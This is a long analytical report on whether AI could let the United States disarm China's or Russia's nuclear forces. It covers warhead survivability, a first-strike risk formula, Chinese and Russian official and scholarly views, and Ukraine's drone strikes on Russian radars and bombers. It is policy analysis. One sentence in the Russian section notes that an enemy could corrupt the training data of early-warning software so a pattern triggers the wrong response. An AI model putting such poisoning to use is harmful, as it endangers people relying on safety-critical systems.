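Pimpale estimates that surveillance capable of finding submarines would take two to four years to build, and that adequate defences would take three to five. Russia and China could not rely on redesigned submarines, which would take five to seven years, but they could cover roads and build decoys within months. The Pentagon figures he cites imply that China added nearly 80 warheads a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate it could add about 160 to 400 in two to five years, but only three to eight of these would survive an attack that destroyed 98 per cent. Against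 a very capable attacker, extra warheads would therefore help much less than better concealment.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures might work even against an AI far more capable than any human. It also notes that others think espionage could make any lead short-lived. Goldstein and Salib add that threatened countries could let more commanders order a launch, or could build systems that fire automatically. These steps could be quick and would not require advanced AI, but they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

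Winter-Levy also warns that if the United States learned to extract much more from the satellite images and intercepts it already collects, Russia and China might not notice that they needed to adapt. This possibility is the strongest support for Pimpale's argument. But a secret improvement in analysis would mainly expose launchers, without putting interceptors in orbit or underwater drones in the Barents Sea.

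### Could the United States do it now, or after gaining a large lead?

The United States almost certainly could not count on disarming either country today. Pimpale himself writes in the longer post that no country can plausibly find all of another's submarines and current American defences are "grossly inadequate" even against limited retaliation. A surprise attack on China in peacetime could come much closer to success than an attack on alerted forces, because most Chinese warheads are in storage. It would still have to stop every available missile from firing, including any already armed.

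If the United States gained a large lead in AI, China would be easier to disarm than Russia on numbers alone, as the table shows. But China has its own AI industry, which should make such a lead harder to gain and keep. Mainly for this reason, the forum post answers "Probably not" to the question of whether the United States could undermine China's deterrent. A disarming strike on China is conceivable if the United States could find nearly all of China's launchers, many silos were still empty, and launch on warning failed. These conditions may not last, because China could fill the silos with existing types of missile.

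Russia has more warheads than China and better-protected submarines, and about 15 warheads would reach the United States even if 99 per cent were destroyed or intercepted. But Russia has no significant AI industry, so an American lead could last longer and Russia might adapt more slowly to new sensors. According to the forum post, Russia will fall so far behind economically that it loses influence without a nuclear attack. That could weaken Russia over decades, but it would still be able to retaliate in the meantime. A disarming strike on Russia would require greater improvements than one on China, especially in anti-submarine warfare and missile defence.

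### Would a president rely on it?

A president might refuse to order an attack even if it would work. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that purported to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. The United States could test sensors and interceptors separately, but it could not rehearse the whole attack against the real force. Winter-Levy notes that even testing a cyberweapon on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war, while a test on a model of the network would be only as reliable as American knowledge of the real one.

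*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a president would have to gain for a first strike to be worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

An attack has a positive expected value only if the value of disarming the rival, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the damage from retaliation, multiplied by the chance of failure, plus any loss from attacking itself. If that last loss is zero and advisers put the chance of success at 99 per cent, disarming the rival must be worth at least one ninety-ninth of the damage from retaliation. If the president thinks there is one chance in five that the advisers are wrong and the true chance is only 50 per cent, the overall chance of success falls to about 89 per cent. Disarming the rival must then be worth about an eighth of the damage from a nuclear attack on the United States.

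The formula assumes that the country stays safe if it waits. A president who believed that nuclear war was about to begin anyway might accept much worse odds. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, partly because US leaders did not want to start another war. This is limited evidence of how a future president would act, because the American arsenal was small for most of that period and the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

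### What would change the verdict

The clearest warning of a change would be several developments that reinforced one another. The United States would need enough moving-target radar satellites to watch Russian or Chinese roads continuously. According to the longer post, the first launches of the new American constellation are expected in 2028. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would matter more if they had also destroyed several missiles launched together in a realistic test with decoys. For submarines, the most important sign would be American vessels or drones following nearly every Russian or Chinese missile submarine on patrol, month after month.

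A conventional war could reveal progress that the United States had kept secret. If American forces destroyed nearly all of an enemy's dispersed mobile launchers within hours, despite decoys and working air defences, the 90 per cent column would appear to understate American capability. Discovering an intruder that could block several independent launch channels would also justify revising the estimates, because the same weakness could disable silos, mobile launchers and submarines together.

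If satellites showed that China had loaded missiles into many of its desert silos and was regularly sending launchers on patrol with warheads on board, a disarming strike would be much harder, even if American sensors had continued to improve.

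## How Chinese analysts and officials see the threat

Many Chinese military researchers fear that AI will let the United States count on being able to disarm China, which it almost certainly cannot do today. The Chinese government has published very little about whether it agrees, so outsiders infer its view largely from articles by officers and scholars, who disagree with one another and write for different readers.

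### How much weight the writings deserve

A white paper from the State Council, China's cabinet, states the government's position, but its drafters, who know that foreign governments will read it, leave out most details. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, Saalman (2026) finds that China's official statements on its nuclear forces contain more guiding principles than operational specifics. She finds few concrete details about nuclear command even in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

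Military journals go into more detail but have less authority. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing advise the PLA on doctrine, so their articles may show what commanders are considering, though not what they have decided. The PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the armed forces, but an opinion article there about drones is not an assessment by the officers who run the nuclear force. University scholars seldom have access to secrets, and when they answer an American journalist's questions, they know officials in Washington will read the answers.

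Kulacki (2024) argues in *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* that anyone can check a satellite photograph of a new silo, but finding out why China built it requires interpreting Chinese publications, which is much less objective.

Some authors also have reasons to stress the threat. Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wrote one of the most detailed Chinese studies, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), on how AI in American weapons affects strategic stability between the two countries. The study appeared in a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and was funded by a Shanghai government grant for research on AI in American nuclear weapons. It recommends that China invest in chips, algorithms and early warning. Ding and Jiang may be entirely sincere, but scholars in this position have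 little to gain from finding that the threat is small.

Jiang's emphasis also depends on the intended reader. In August 2026, Jiang wrote *What is nuclear order?* in English for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It explores how China and the United States could cooperate on strategic stability. The Chinese article also calls for cooperation and global rules, but only after urging China to improve its ability to fight with AI. Someone who read only one of the two could easily misjudge Jiang's priorities.

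### The New York Times investigation

Chris Buckley, the chief China correspondent of the New York Times, published a review of Chinese writings on this threat on 23 November 2026. He examined more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former US officials, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese researchers he read warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

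Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that these risks weigh heavily in China's strategic thinking. *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, an account of the investigation in Taiwan's United Daily News, reports Sun as saying that China has to assess whether the United States might, in an extreme case, combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. This combination did the most damage to China in the earlier calculations.

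The investigation cites two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences who wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies in its nuclear decision systems to cut decision time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* presents this as a scenario. Nobody has measured such a reduction, and none of these accounts explains how the researchers arrived at the figure.

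It is also unclear why a faster American decision would endanger Chinese missiles. A missile takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, so American leaders would have about that long to respond to an attack on the United States. But a president planning a first strike could take weeks to decide.

Speed would matter more if American commanders waited for a launcher to appear and then asked permission to attack it. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that China fears something similar, an American strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. The table uses Li's method for launchers on ordinary roads to show roughly how much difference speed would make. It assumes that each launcher drives at 40 km/h, the attacking missile takes 14 minutes to arrive, and the decision is the only delay before firing.

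| Time to decide | Warheads needed per launcher | Warheads needed for all 132 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 80 | about 10,500 |
| 15 minutes | about 35 | about 4,600 |
| 90 seconds | about 10 | about 1,300 |

The last total is just below the roughly 1,370 warheads on deployed US missiles, though using that many would leave almost none for the silos. But a president who had already decided on war could approve the attacks in advance and let officers update the targets, which would remove the delay without using AI in the decision. Software that recognised and tracked launchers faster would therefore threaten China more than software that helped a president decide faster.

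Chinese authors have used similar numbers before. Ding and Jiang cite a 2020 claim that a team at Carnegie Mellon University had used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The US Army reported the same reduction that year for an exercise in conventional targeting, which involves far simpler decisions than whether to use nuclear weapons.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the investigation does not demonstrate that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. People who write about AI and nuclear weapons also tend to think the subject is important, so 100 studies show that the worry is widespread among specialists but not how common it is among commanders.

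### Fears for launchers, submarines and silos

Chinese concern about this kind of attack began before the current AI boom. China Brief cites Zhang Yan of the PLA's National Defence University, who argued in 2018 that conventional long-range precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. A year later, another analyst wrote that American improvements in detecting, tracking and attacking missiles were weakening mutual vulnerability. AI made the fear worse because it could speed up the search for targets, the slowest part of the attack.

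In an August 2018 report for Tsinghua's Centre for International Security and Strategy, as summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers by making retaliation less credible, even if it remained possible. They wrote that better reconnaissance had made China and Russia more worried about American efforts to track mobile launchers. Uncrewed weapons that were hard to detect and could get through defences would add to the danger by making an attack less risky for the attacker. Leaders on both sides would then feel more pressure to strike first, and the resulting arms race might lead countries to deploy unsafe AI.

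Another publication from the same centre, in September 2019, dealt with counterforce more directly, arguing that AI could strengthen an attack on nuclear weapons by detecting targets, sorting data and speeding up decisions. But AI could help with each of these tasks without helping enough to disarm a country.

According to China Brief, a July 2021 article in PLA Daily warned that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and destroy missiles, command posts and warning systems before China could retaliate. The article called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on mutual assured destruction. If swarms could do this, the United States could attack China's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, which might make a president less reluctant to try.

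Chinese authors worry about missile submarines partly because China has fewer of them than other nuclear powers do, and China's perform worse. In December 2024, an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing gave this as the reason researchers were studying how AI affects such submarines.

Ding and Jiang argue that AI would improve the weapons and aircraft that the United States could use in a first strike, expose Chinese missile bases and submarines, and strengthen American missile defences. They argue that these changes together could shift the balance towards the attacker and give Washington a stronger motive to strike first. They present this only as a possibility and don't estimate how many Chinese missiles would survive.

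### American evidence in Chinese articles

Many of the facts in these articles come from the United States. Ding and Jiang write that American stealth drones secretly drop sensors, and that fusion software turns the data into constantly updated pictures of missile bases and patrol routes. Their source, Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, often describes such programmes using words like "likely", as Ross noted, but Ding and Jiang omit these qualifications. They also cite a 2018 Reuters report about secret Pentagon projects that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles.

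Some of their other examples are less worrying than they first appear. Researchers at the University of Missouri trained software to find suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images, but those sites are fixed and have a distinctive layout, unlike a launcher parked under trees. Ding and Jiang also mention Pathfinder, a program that helps the command responsible for North America's air defences analyse radar data. By their own account, it has proved able to detect and track small drones, which is little evidence that it could pick out a nuclear warhead among decoys in space.

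Saalman found the same reliance on Western writing and American systems across Chinese academic work on the subject. These studies are therefore good evidence of what the scholars believe, but poor independent evidence that American AI can find Chinese missiles, because they partly repeat American claims.

### Fears about bad information

Chinese analysts also worry that AI will mislead the people who make nuclear decisions. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the foreign ministry's China Institute of International Studies, published an article on how AI in nuclear command systems could raise the risk of escalation. According to Clubic, two PLA institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

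Ding and Jiang doubt that keeping a person in charge is a sufficient safeguard. They argue that commanders under extreme time pressure would come to depend on the machine's advice, and that people tend to accept a computer's output without checking it. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli program for choosing targets in Gaza, whose operators reportedly did little more than approve its choices. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, similarly told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

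This fear is easier to justify than the fear of a disarming strike, because software can mislead a commander without locating any launchers. China would also face this problem with its own software, even if American intentions improved. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, has written that if nobody can see how an AI-enabled nuclear control system works, people may doubt its decisions in an emergency.

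### The doubters and the optimists

Other Chinese experts think the danger to launchers and submarines is exaggerated. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies*, summarised in China Brief, argued that drones with conventional explosives could not destroy hardened silos and had a shorter range than ballistic missiles. It said they would have difficulty reaching launchers in mountain caves and submarines in large oceans. It also questioned whether anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to search the necessary area.

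The objection about explosives still holds, since AI does not make a small warhead more powerful. But a drone that could not destroy a launcher might still find it and send its position to a missile, so the doubters are more convincing about drones as weapons than as sensors. The earlier search calculations also support their point about underwater drones.

Even Chen and Zhu thought the problem could be managed. They suggested strengthening silos, attacking the enemy's sensors, and using deception, including data designed to fool the enemy's software. Geist later made a similar argument for deception. Chen and Zhu also thought better reconnaissance could give governments that distrust each other more reliable information about what the other side was doing. But a satellite good enough to show Beijing that no attack was coming could also help it find targets, and American satellites have the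 same two uses.

Several authors expect AI to improve warning of an attack. In 2021 contributors to the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* argued that it could screen incoming data, separate real alarms from false ones, and give commanders more time to think. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make arms control more effective by improving inspections of nuclear arsenals. Despite their fears, Ding and Jiang also want China to use AI in its warning and command systems so that its leaders have more time to decide and are less likely to act on an error.

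A Chinese writer can be optimistic about China's own AI and still worry about America's. For example, someone who expects AI to improve Chinese warning systems may not believe that Chinese launchers are safe from American sensors. Sorting writers into optimists and pessimists would hide this overlap and make the debate look more evenly balanced than it is.

### Why the fear has force in Beijing

For decades China had a very small arsenal. Around 2000 it had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and as late as 2020 the Pentagon estimated its whole stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. If Wu's model is right, Beijing accepted this because it thought American planners could never be sure of destroying every missile. AI especially threatens this kind of deterrent because it could make those planners more certain, whereas a country that relied on several hundred surviving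 warheads could lose some of them without much effect.

American policy has given Beijing little reassurance. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, which left each vulnerable to the other's retaliation, but no US administration has formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China. One American objection to doing so is that Beijing might use conventional force more readily, for example against Taiwan, if it was sure the United States feared Chinese nuclear retaliation. Japan and other allies might then doubt American protection.

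Some Americans have seen this reluctance as pointless. In 2009 a Council on Foreign Relations task force led by William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, described mutual vulnerability with China as a fact to manage rather than a policy to accept or reject. For years, US policy came close to this position in practice, relying on nuclear deterrence rather than interceptors against large Chinese missile attacks. In January 2022 the United States and China also joined Russia, Britain and France in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won. But that declaration is weaker than a promise not to seek the ability to disarm China, and Golden Dome is meant to stop Chinese missiles too.

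The refusal can look to Beijing like evidence of a plan to escape Chinese retaliation, but it could also reflect American concern about allies. Chinese planners cannot tell which explanation will be true of a future president, so they have reason to prepare for the worse one.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, told the New York Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese concern. According to United Daily News, Chinese experts fear that the United States could put AI into nuclear-related systems faster than China can. The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and a US commission reported in November 2026 that the PLA was still trying to get Nvidia's best ones.

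Chips would help the United States train better recognition software and examine more images, but would not supply the satellites it needs to find launchers. The US lead in chips may affect Chinese opinion more than it affects the US ability to find launchers, because Chinese analysts can see that lead but cannot see the software that American agencies use.

### The official line

The State Council's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, says that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires and repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It describes "a lean and effective nuclear force system" with early warning, command and control, rapid response and the ability to get through missile defences, and names survivability as one of the aims.

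These requirements match the ways an attacker could defeat a second strike. But the passages Saalman quotes do not give American AI as the reason for them. Conventional missiles, ordinary satellites and Golden Dome would each be enough to justify the same requirements.

On military AI, the paper says that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must remain under human control. Saalman notes that this wording is broader than that of the 2024 statement by Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden, which dealt specifically with nuclear weapons. The change might mean that Beijing wants more freedom to use AI in its nuclear forces. It might also mean very little, because Chinese diplomats had already used the broader phrase in a 2021 paper for the United Nations.

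Chinese officials have been more direct about politics than about technology. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that they are saying increasingly clearly that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before addressing nuclear issues. If the officials mean this, they see American capabilities as dangerous mainly because they think the United States is hostile, and technical evidence that China's launchers are safe would only partly reassure them.

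### The PLA's own AI

China is developing many of the same uses of AI that its researchers fear. The studies Buckley read focus particularly on the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. Some examine how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons avoid enemy defences. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian account of his investigation, adds that Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI could protect China's nuclear forces.

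Saalman lists Chinese systems that technical, media and industry reports link to AI, including early-warning radars, satellites, underwater vehicles and guidance for the DF-26 missile. She cautions that Beijing reveals much less than Washington about its nuclear command system, which makes it hard to know where in that system China uses AI.

Some Chinese researchers also want to use AI against the other side's nuclear forces. China Brief describes proposals to build large numbers of cheap underwater drones that would watch the narrow waters submarines must pass through and follow any missile submarine they found. Ding and Jiang, who fear for China's submarines, list anti-submarine warfare among the fields in which China has made breakthroughs. They cite Chinese research on a radar that could detect the tiny movements of the sea surface caused by a submarine's sound.

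A government can both fear a technology and want it, so China's own research into military AI does not necessarily mean that its complaints about American AI are insincere. Chinese engineers who believed that AI could find American submarines would have good reason to worry about China's own. Their research is evidence that some people in China take the capability seriously. It is weaker evidence of what they think about nuclear war, because the PLA would want drones, better radars and faster targeting for a conventional war over Taiwan even if nobody had nuclear weapons.

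AI is also unlikely to have been the original reason for China's nuclear build-up, though it may have made Beijing more determined to continue. Xi began expanding the nuclear force about ten years ago so that enough missiles would survive a first strike. That was before Chen and Zhu wrote their report and long before the AI models of 2026.

Ding and Jiang draw on a 2006 textbook by Li Bin, the scholar who studied radar satellites and mobile launchers. Li argued that a country's decisions about weapons are more likely to follow from its sense of threat than from the threat itself. China might therefore react strongly to American AI even if that AI could not find its missiles. To judge whether China was reacting this way, an assessor would need to see changes meant specifically to defeat AI, such as decoys that imitate a launcher's heat and radio traffic, or crews that stop following regular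 routes. Such changes would be better evidence of what commanders believe than more articles would be.

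## How Russian officials and analysts see the threat

For more than 20 years, Russian officials have complained about the possibility of an American attack that would destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces with precise conventional weapons and rely on missile defences to stop the rest. AI could make such an attack easier, but Russian officials seldom describe American AI as a danger to their missiles.

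### A fear older than AI

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and eventually limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one site each, with up to 100 interceptors. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty to build a defence against states such as North Korea. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the ABM Treaty allowed at one site. Moscow therefore objects less to the present defence than to the lack of any limit on a future one.

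In the 2000s the Pentagon began a programme called prompt global strike to develop conventional weapons that could hit any place on Earth within about an hour. It first proposed replacing the nuclear warheads on a few submarine-launched missiles with conventional ones. Congress refused to pay for this, partly because Russia could not have told whether an approaching missile was nuclear. The Pentagon then turned to gliders that a rocket would release at very high speed, but both flights of the longest-range design, in 2010 and 2011, ended early. The weapons that resulted have much shorter ranges.

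Russian leaders kept complaining after these failures. In 2013 Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, cited estimates that American precision weapons could destroy 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's nuclear potential within hours. According to lecture slides by Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, Putin said in 2015 that a strategy for a "first disarming strike" already existed and included precise non-nuclear weapons. In December 2022 Putin described such a strike as an attack on command posts.

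A 90 per cent loss, Rogozin's figure, would leave Russia with roughly 160 warheads on missiles, far more than the number of American interceptors, so it would not disarm Russia. Most long-range American conventional weapons are also slow. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. Russia can launch its silo missiles within minutes, so it could fire them before most of the cruise missiles arrived, unless it failed to notice the attack or its leaders could not send the order. A conventional strike would therefore have the best chance if it hit radars and command posts first, as Putin's 2022 description implies.

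Some Russian specialists saw conventional weapons as a more serious obstacle to arms control than missile defence. In *Strategic Dialogue*, Arbatov (2013) argued that restarting talks with Washington depended mainly on an agreement on modern long-range conventional weapons, rather than on missile interceptors.

Putin nevertheless made missile defence the main justification for the new weapons he presented to parliament in March 2018, including the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile. He said that unless Russia acted, American defences would eventually make its nuclear arsenal worthless. Stefanovich (2025) adds in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* that Washington then used the Russian weapons to justify developing its own arsenal. In May 2025 Putin and Xi jointly called Golden Dome deeply destabilising.

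Russia has also spent heavily on defence against conventional attack. *Entanglement* (Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, 2017) describes a programme against "air-space attack" that took about a fifth of the planned arms budget through 2020, or 3.4 trillion roubles ($106 billion at the time), and included plans for up to 3,000 interceptors. Spending on this scale is better evidence of official concern than speeches are, but it doesn't prove that the generals expected a disarming strike. *Entanglement* reports that Russian military writers never clearly defined an air-space attack, and that senior officers and arms companies had lobbied for the programme. The three writers suspected that the military wanted a way out of the stalemate of mutual vulnerability, but thought that neither Russia nor the United States could disarm the other.

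### The 2024 nuclear doctrine

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Putin approved in November of that year, sets out the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Two are directly relevant to a disarming strike.

Paragraph 19(c) covers enemy actions against important state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". An early-warning radar or a command bunker is an obvious example. The clause depends on the attack's effect, not the weapon, so it could apply to a conventional missile, a small drone or a computer network intrusion. The 2020 version of the doctrine contained nearly the same condition.

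Paragraph 19(e), which is new, covers reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" and on their crossing Russia's border. It lists aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons. The older text mentioned warning of an attack only for ballistic missiles. The new paragraph adds the slower weapons in Rogozin's scenario, so Russia would not have to wait for them to hit its silos before responding.

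Both clauses allow a nuclear response but do not require one, and the president makes the decision. The doctrine does not define "massive", and it lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of Russian deterrence. Ukraine has since sent more than 100 drones into Russia in a single night many times, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons.

The timing also suggests that fear of a disarming strike was not the only motive for the changes. Putin signed the document as Ukraine was striking the Bryansk region with American-made missiles, as the Belfer Center at Harvard noted. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes that, to justify nuclear use, a conventional attack now has to pose only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, while the 2020 text required a threat to the existence of the state. That change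 seems aimed at governments arming Ukraine.

The doctrine does not mention AI, but its list of military dangers includes missile defences, precise conventional weapons, combat drones and weapons in space, all of which may use AI. A reader can infer that Moscow would see better software as making these dangers worse.

### What Russian specialists write about AI

Two groups of Russian authors, who seldom overlap, write about AI and nuclear weapons. One discusses technical uses such as early warning in military journals, and the other discusses strategic stability in international relations journals. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography by the Russian researcher Oleg Shakirov, covers both. He found concern that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. He proposed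 that governments list such fears and examine each one, because debates about AI and nuclear weapons tend to start from the worst case.

Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian specialist in autonomous weapons, expressed most clearly the fear that AI could help conventional weapons do the work of nuclear ones. In a 2018 work quoted by Karasev (2020) in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, he argued that machine learning and autonomy allow non-strategic weapons to perform strategic missions. For example, a cruise missile that could recognise a mobile launcher by itself might destroy a target that planners once assigned to a nuclear warhead.

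Karasev accepted part of this argument. He noted that AI might expose targets once thought invulnerable, such as submarines, which underwater drones could find, and that this would increase the incentive to strike first. But he saw "no serious evidence" that the proposed military uses of AI would work as well as expected, and almost no specific examples. AI has improved greatly since 2020, so his assessment is a poor guide to present software. It is less outdated on submarines, because there is no public evidence that anyone can track Russia's whole submarine force.

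He also thinks AI could make it safer for Russia to rely on launch on warning. Better analysis of radar and satellite data would make a false alarm less likely to cause a launch, and faster processing would give leaders more time to decide. But an enemy could corrupt the software's training data so that a particular pattern later triggered the wrong response.

Russian specialists disagree about how exposed their command system is to hackers. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov thought it was probably not vulnerable because it is isolated and well protected, but they worried more about the radio links to early-warning satellites. Karasev was less confident, because replacing or repairing old equipment removes some of its protection. The Defence Ministry had announced that its missile forces would switch completely to digital communications by 2020.

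Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a state institute in Moscow, argues in a 2025 article that no new technology is always stabilising or destabilising, because the effect depends on how a country uses it and how its rivals respond. He treats AI as one concern alongside hypersonic weapons and military satellites, and considers the greatest threat to be strikes on nuclear command systems, on the ground and in space. He expects people to learn more about AI's limits as its use spreads.

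Stefanovich is more suspicious of American policy than of the technology. He calls Washington's campaign for human control over nuclear decisions rather cynical, given American interest in using AI in nuclear command. His example is Lattice, software from the American company Anduril that will process data from military satellites, including those used for early warning. Processing sensor data is very different from ordering a launch, so the example doesn't show Washington breaking its own principle. But the principle doesn't reassure him, because American software could become much better at finding and tracking missiles while a human still made every decision to fire.

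Much of the Russian literature is about how AI could help Russia's own forces. In a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich described a proposed supply system for mobile-launcher units that would reduce how much information they transmit, which might also give American listeners less to intercept. One team built a neural network to predict when missile parts would wear out, but tested it on air-conditioning equipment. These projects are modest, but they don't show what Russia does in secret. Stefanovich worried most that officers might come to base their judgements entirely on a machine's conclusions, even if humans formally kept the decision.

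The most direct evidence of official concern comes from speeches about Western military AI in general. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) compared American and Russian official statements. It found that Russian leaders portray Western AI and autonomous weapons as direct threats to Russia's security and to strategic stability, according to *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026).

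The claim that Moscow fears AI will expose its missiles is therefore partly an inference. Russian officials say that they fear a disarming strike and that Western military AI threatens them. A few specialists explicitly connect the two, but the official statements described here do not. The connection is plausible because AI could help find Russia's mobile launchers, which is the hardest part of such an attack. Russian planners might still consider AI a minor addition to a threat they associate mainly with missiles and interceptors.

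### The attacks on early-warning radars

Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic sites show how Moscow behaved when conventional weapons hit parts of its nuclear forces. On 23 May 2024, drones struck the early-warning radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia. Satellite photographs showed damage to at least one of its two radar buildings. Three days later, a drone attacked another station near Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine, causing little confirmed damage.

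The Armavir radars detect ballistic missiles from the south, including any fired by American submarines in the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean. Losing them would leave a gap in radar coverage, but satellites could still detect launches from those areas, and other radars cover the northern routes that missiles from the United States would take. A Ukrainian official said the stations had monitored Ukrainian military activity. They would have detected little of the low-flying drone traffic, though they might have tracked ballistic missiles.

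AI probably mattered little in the drone attacks on the radars. The radar buildings are large and never move, so a drone could reach them with satellite navigation. Some Ukrainian drones reportedly used image-matching software when jamming blocked that navigation, but no public account establishes that the drones in these attacks did.

Rogozin, by then a senator, alleged that the United States was deeply involved in the attacks on Russian warning radars. An American official told the Washington Post that the United States was concerned about the attacks because Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was the target. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov warned that Russia could respond asymmetrically. An attack on a warning radar appears to meet one of the conditions for nuclear use in the 2020 doctrine, then in force, which covered attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia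 did not use nuclear weapons, perhaps because it judged the damage limited or knew that no American first strike was following.

### The attack on the bombers

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries that it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. The drones hit aircraft at bases as far apart as Murmansk in the Arctic and Irkutsk in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten, among them Tu-95 bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles.

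The bombers matter less for quick retaliation than Russia's missiles, which carry most of its deployed warheads. But the operation showed that an attacker with cheap conventional weapons could destroy nuclear-capable aircraft thousands of kilometres from the front without using an air force or long-range missiles.

According to the Ukrainian security service, operators controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks, and AI took over if a drone lost its signal. It then followed a planned route and guided the drone to a chosen point on the aircraft. Ukrainian developers reportedly trained the software on Soviet bombers in a museum. AI may have made some of the final attacks more reliable, but agents did the hardest part, which was getting the lorries into place undetected.

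The bombers were also parked in the open at airfields visible in commercial satellite images. Mobile launchers in their garrisons might be similarly exposed, since even a small explosive charge could damage a missile's canister. But an attacker would first have to find launchers hidden in a forest, and small drones could not damage a closed silo. Spiderweb is good evidence of the danger of a surprise attack in peacetime, but it does little to show that AI can find dispersed forces.

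Moscow's accusations focused more on foreign data than on software. Andrei Kelin, Russia's ambassador in London, told Sky News that such an attack required geospatial data that only Britain and the United States had. He accepted Trump's denial of American involvement but noted that Britain had not issued a denial. No public evidence shows that either country supplied data for the attack, and commercial images could have shown where the aircraft were parked.

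The accusation could have had serious consequences, because paragraph 11 of the 2024 doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. If Moscow had blamed Washington, it could have presented Spiderweb as an American attack on its nuclear forces. Instead, Putin told Trump he would have to respond, and Russia struck Kyiv and other Ukrainian cities with conventional missiles and drones. Ryabkov said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them.

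Moscow's restraint after Ukraine's attacks in 2024 and 2025 does not show how it would react to the same damage from American weapons. Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike, so Russia had time to investigate and no need to fire its missiles before losing them.

### Whether Russian deterrence follows a different logic

Luba Zatsepina, a political scientist at Liverpool John Moores University, argues that AI could worsen misunderstandings because Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence, in her account, mainly means threatening to respond if the enemy acts. *Sderzhivanie* can involve acting first to shape what the enemy does, in peace and in war, with military and non-military means. It also uses ambiguity deliberately.

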